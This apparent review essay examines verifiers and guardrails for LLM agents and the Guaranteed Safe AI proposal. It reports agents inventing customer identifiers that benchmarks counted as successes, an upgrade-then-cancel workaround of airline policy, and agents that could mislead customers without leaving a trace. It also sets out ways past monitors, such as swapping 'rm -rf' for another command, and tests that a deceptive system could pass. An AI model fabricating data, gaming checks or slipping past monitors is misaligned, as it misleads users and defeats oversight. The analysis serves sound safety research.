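Most violations involved invented identifiers. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B made up customer or order details in 93.7% of episodes. In one episode, the customer was reluctant to give personal information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

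Agents rarely recovered from a rejection. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which the rule-aware verifier had blocked it. In retail, agents almost never recovered from rejections on safety grounds, although the GPT-OSS-20B result rests on only three cases. In a separate retail test, increasing the limit from 15 turns to 30 raised the success rate by only two percentage points, and increasing it to 80 added nothing more.

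Triad and Triad-Safety used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct calls, partly because every planning and verification message lengthened the text that later calls had to process. Sah and colleagues call this extra work the *verifier tax*.

### Why the results differ

The tax is real, but the study doesn't show that checking made agents complete fewer tasks safely. The safe success rate (SSR) was already between 0 and 2.6% without a verifier, and it stayed about the same or rose slightly with one. Dantas and colleagues cite the study for the claim that "enforcement reduces SSR", but its results don't show a reduction. They list the claim among the field's main ones, though they rate its certainty as very low.

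Sah and colleagues' study differs from Agent-C mainly in its checker. Agent-C uses a program that compares calls and arguments exactly, while the study used the same small language model as the actor, with a different prompt. That prompt instructed the verifier to approve every search for a customer's identity, because the agent needs these searches to identify the customer. The agent also enters invented names and postcodes in these searches, so following the prompt meant approving many of the most common violations.

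Another weakness was that the last proposal ran anyway if the verifier rejected three in a row. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and treating those episodes as failures changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. More than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted, but those proposals seldom led to safe completion. A better verifier and a better actor would therefore probably both have helped more than a stricter limit.

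Kamath and colleagues' results for DynaGuard, a language-model judge, also suggest that the kind of checker matters. On retail tasks, DynaGuard raised conformance for all three Qwen models but lowered safe success to 7–10%, from 11–26% without a guardrail. Agent-C raised safe success to 42–53% with the same models and tasks. Model size alone can't explain the gap between the studies, since Qwen3-8B with Agent-C reached 42% safe success in retail and GLM-4-9B is about as large.

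The studies also count violations differently. Sah and colleagues count any invented identifier as a violation. Agent-C's rule for opening an order requires a successful customer lookup that matches the order's owner, but it doesn't check where the name came from. "John Doe" would fail unless he owned the order, but an agent that guessed the owner's real name would pass. Sah and colleagues propose having a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. This is easy to express as a tool-call rule if the trace also records what the customer typed.

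Agent-C therefore shows that a program can exactly enforce rules over a trace without making agents less useful, at least on routine customer service. Sah and colleagues' experiment shows that a small model with a safety prompt can't provide the same guarantee, and that an agent needs to find a compliant alternative after a refusal. Soteria's retail results suggest that giving the agent a route in advance can help.

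### Writing the right rules

Mistakes in the rules matter more when enforcement is exact, because the checker enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules, checked them by hand against each clause of the policy, and wrote the missing ones themselves. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. When they audited their results, they still found rules they had written incorrectly or left out.

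Dantas and colleagues consider specification the field's main bottleneck. Their strongest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A verifier that works from a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan.

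These figures are weak evidence about today's agents because GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a planning problem describes a starting point and a goal, not a safety rule. Agent-C's experiment is closer to the task. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the tool list and a detailed example, and had it write the rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B had 100% conformance and a safe success rate of 42.1%, the same as with human-written rules.

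But the experiment used only one agent and only ordinary customers. The generated rule that Kamath and colleagues print, which covers access to a customer's personal details, is also flawed. The human version requires a successful lookup and lets the agent request details only for the customer it found. The generated version requires the lookup but accepts any customer number, so an agent could identify Ana and then open Ben's records. The test was unlikely to reveal this because ordinary customers ask about their own accounts. The 17 retail tasks with malicious customers would have been a better test, but Kamath and colleagues didn't run them with the generated rules.

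The other flaw is an "or" that should be an "and". The generated rule lists six actions, including cancelling, returning and exchanging an order, and seems meant to require that the agent read the customer's details before each one. It joins the six requirements with "or":

$$\text{Before}(\text{cancel}, \text{details}) \;\vee\; \text{Before}(\text{return}, \text{details}) \;\vee\; \dots$$

A *Before* rule about returns holds automatically in any session without a return. One requirement that holds this way is enough to make the whole expression true, so an agent could cancel an order without reading the details as long as it left at least one of the other five actions unused. Kamath and colleagues describe these requirements as extra checks that the rules for other tools already cover, so the mistake may have done no harm here. But a quick reader would think the rule was stricter than the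 human one.

People can also disagree about what a policy means. In one of He and colleagues' airline tasks, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class, which customers may cancel, and then cancelled it. The benchmark scored this as a success, but He and colleagues call it a workaround the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked for flights already taken. But its eligibility rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, retrieved it again and made the flight check could satisfy that rule. Someone has to decide whether the policy allows the upgrade before anyone can write the right formula.

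### Harms that leave no trace

The trace does not record all information reliably. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's consent before changing an order. Agent-C represents consent by a call, "action confirmed", which the agent makes. The checker can ensure that this call comes before the change, but even a correctly parsed call shows only that the model reported consent, not that the customer agreed.

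Free-form arguments cause a similar problem. Soteria's email rules require a subject, a body and an address containing "@", all of which a fraudulent message can have. Soteria's rule against destructive terminal commands looks for strings such as "rm -rf", so an agent could delete the same files with a different command or a short script. More detailed rules could catch more of these cases, but when a tool accepts arbitrary text or code, a monitor can learn little about what a call will do from the tool's name.

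Other harms come from what the agent says. Suppose a customer asks whether a fare is refundable, and the agent wrongly says no without making a tool call. The customer gives up and loses the money, but the trace is empty, so it satisfies every "only after" rule. An agent could also pressure a customer into buying insurance, reveal one customer's address to another after a permitted lookup, or give dangerous medical advice. A rule can control which records the agent opens, but not whether it describes them honestly. Checking that requires judging the meaning of a reply, usually with another language model, which makes errors of its own.

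## The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Rules over tool calls can't forbid an agent from misleading a customer, because the trace doesn't record what the customer believes or loses. To forbid outcomes like that, a designer needs a model of what the AI's actions do to people and things. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring such a model for the most capable AI systems and for those in safety-critical uses. They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance, because testers miss failures and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test.

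### World model, specification and verifier

The *world model* $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the designer may not know the true probabilities. People are especially hard to predict, so the model can allow a class of human behaviours, and the rule must then hold for every behaviour in that class.

The *safety specification* $\psi$ uses the model's variables to state what is acceptable. It gives each pair of policy $\pi$ and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The *verifier* takes the policy, the model and the specification, and returns a range for that number:

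$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,1].$$

The system qualifies if the range lies within limits people have set, for example above 0.999999. Ideally the verifier also returns a proof that others can check.

The water-tank shield already had all three parts: a 602-state model, a few rules and an algorithm for solving the game they define. As with a shield, the policy can stay a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They also acknowledge that a more abstract model can make rules easier to state and check but predictions less accurate.

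The proposal ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one scale is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
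| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures |
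| 5 | None; the rule must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
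| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, they consider level 9 enough because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. A driving rule about "pedestrians" that depends on a neural detector would be a level 4 specification.

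### From a DNA order to a decision

One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It accepts a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the limit is one in a million.

A laboratory orders the sequence for a common enzyme. The world model, which relates molecular structure to disease, estimates the risk at between one and three in ten million. The verifier confirms that the whole range is below the limit, and the machine makes the DNA. The next order codes for an unfamiliar protein, and the model's estimate ranges from almost zero to one in a thousand. The verifier can't confirm that the risk is low enough, so the machine doesn't make the DNA, although the sequence may be harmless.

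This procedure doesn't prove that the true risk lies inside the model's range. Biologists have to judge that before anyone relies on the system. If they considered only viruses and forgot that someone could insert a sequence directly into human cells, the range would be too low, but the verifier would still issue a correct proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Its rule refers to sequences and needs no model of the human body. People then have to judge whether the list is complete, and it won't include pathogens that nobody has seen before.

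### What the model leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a model of disease good enough for such proofs is far out of reach. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements to start from, and a multi-year Google project mapped only about a millionth of a brain.

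Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, agrees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't know what much of our DNA and RNA does, and compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needn't be complete, because it can include its own uncertainty. One reader of Dickson's post adds that the proposal concerns narrower questions than simulating whole bodies. Both points are fair, but the first shifts the problem from safety to usefulness, because if nobody knows what a protein does, a realistic uncertainty range is wide and the machine has to refuse the order.

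They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But an AI could have such a model without people being able to read and audit it. They concede that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model has to cover human behaviour. A plan also needs good predictions only for the course it follows, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

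Human psychology may be the hardest thing to model. When Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone could build a model that covers every way an AI might exploit people's minds. A designer could allow for every possible human reaction, but then almost any message might lead to disaster in the model, and the verifier would block it. Limiting the AI to outputs such as a schedule for a power grid avoids much of this problem but rules out a chatbot. The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain, and the original paper gives no estimate.

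### Defining harm in the model's variables

Even an accurate model wouldn't determine which outcomes count as harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not help spread misinformation. Its answer could end up in a speech or in a stranger's inbox, so the modeller can't know whose minds to include in the model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm based on causal models. An action is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. For example, an airline agent might wrongly tell a customer that a fare isn't refundable, where losing the money is rated 0.3 and getting the refund 0.8. If the default is 0.8, because customers normally receive what the airline owes them, the answer was harmful. If the default is 0.3, because this customer would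 have lost the money without asking, the outcome is no worse than the default, so the answer wasn't harmful under this definition.

The definition is precise, but it leaves most of the disagreement about harm unresolved, because people can still disagree about which default to use. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point. They also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure, because a capable AI that optimises for the substitute may find actions that satisfy it and still hurt people.

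They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety has to formalise what the AI should do, and that AI can help people draft and criticise specifications. Many useful rules also avoid the word "harm", such as a rule that a chip must work only in one location. That is a good reason to start with narrow rules, but it doesn't show how to write the broad ones that a general-purpose assistant would need.

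### Proofs about models and failures in the world

Dickson's most general objection is that a proof covers symbols and not the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software had no internal bugs. But by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%.

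Dickson also accuses the advocates of expecting failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme to develop the proposal, replied that the approach needs only a quantifiable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including errors in the model. If a policy provably obeys the rule in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the policy obeys the rule in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

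$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this is 97% over 30 steps but 37% over 1,000. No proof supplies $\epsilon$, so people have to estimate it from observations, much as in ordinary testing. The estimate may be too low for a capable AI. If the AI searches through many plans for one that passes the verifier, it may find one that passes only because the model is wrong about it.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking during operation whether observations still fit the model, with a trusted backup system to take over if they don't. Another commenter on Ammann's reply supports such monitoring but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the name "guaranteed safe" is misleading because it leaves out this condition.

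The best argument for the proposal is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets regulators and critics examine and challenge them. This is an advantage even when the resulting probability is only an estimate.

### A guardrail that considers several theories

The DNA example used a single world model. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to limit the risk when many theories of the world fit the data.

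Their guardrail gives each theory $i$ a starting probability $P(i)$ and updates it as data arrive. They prove that if the true theory $i^*$ is among the candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its updated probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. This holds because, when the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.

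A cautious guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose probability is at least some $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$ and assume the worst of them:

$$\text{true risk of harm} \;\le\; \max_{i \,:\, P(i \mid \text{data}) \ge \alpha} \;\text{risk of harm according to } i.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds at every step and for every action. In an invented example, the true theory had a starting probability of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, so the threshold is just under 0.5%. An agent proposes an action, and three theories remain.

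| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.4% | 1% |
| C | 0.6% | 40% |

The average risk is about 0.4%, which would pass a limit of 1%. But theory C is still above the threshold, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action. If more data reduce C's probability to 0.3%, C falls below the threshold, the bound drops to 1% and the action passes.

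The theorem doesn't help if the true theory is missing from the list. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability either, so the designer has to guess a safe threshold. With a million equally likely theories, the threshold would be about one in 20 million, and some surviving theory might predict disaster for almost any action. Every theory also needs a variable for harm, which brings back the problem of defining harm. Exact updating usually takes too much computation to be practical. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate it, but the theorem assumes exact probabilities.

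### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and later handed over to Ammann. It originally had three areas: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would use those tools; and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April that nine teams would work on applications.

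A few months later, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities that the area was meant to develop. The updated programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a second reason. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, but such agreement now looked less likely to come in time.

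ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices.

Most of the programme's results so far are groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of the chain's processes and is now working with companies on applications. Other teams are developing the languages for world models and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed by September 2026. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper that controls an advanced AI in the physical world. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

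The clearest demonstrations come from software. In an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues called the expert labour behind such proofs a very high burden and predicted that AI could take over much of it, as is now happening for software.

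But the objections about biology and psychology would remain even if proofs became cheaper. Engineers can describe precisely what each instruction in compiled code does because they designed the processors that run it, but nobody has a comparable description of a virus or a customer. Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, and expects that anyone who built only such tools would lose out to developers of general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect costs to fall once the specifications and tools exist, because developers can reuse them for new systems. Neither side has measured how much useful work an advanced AI could do behind a gatekeeper.

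As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of many AI agents.
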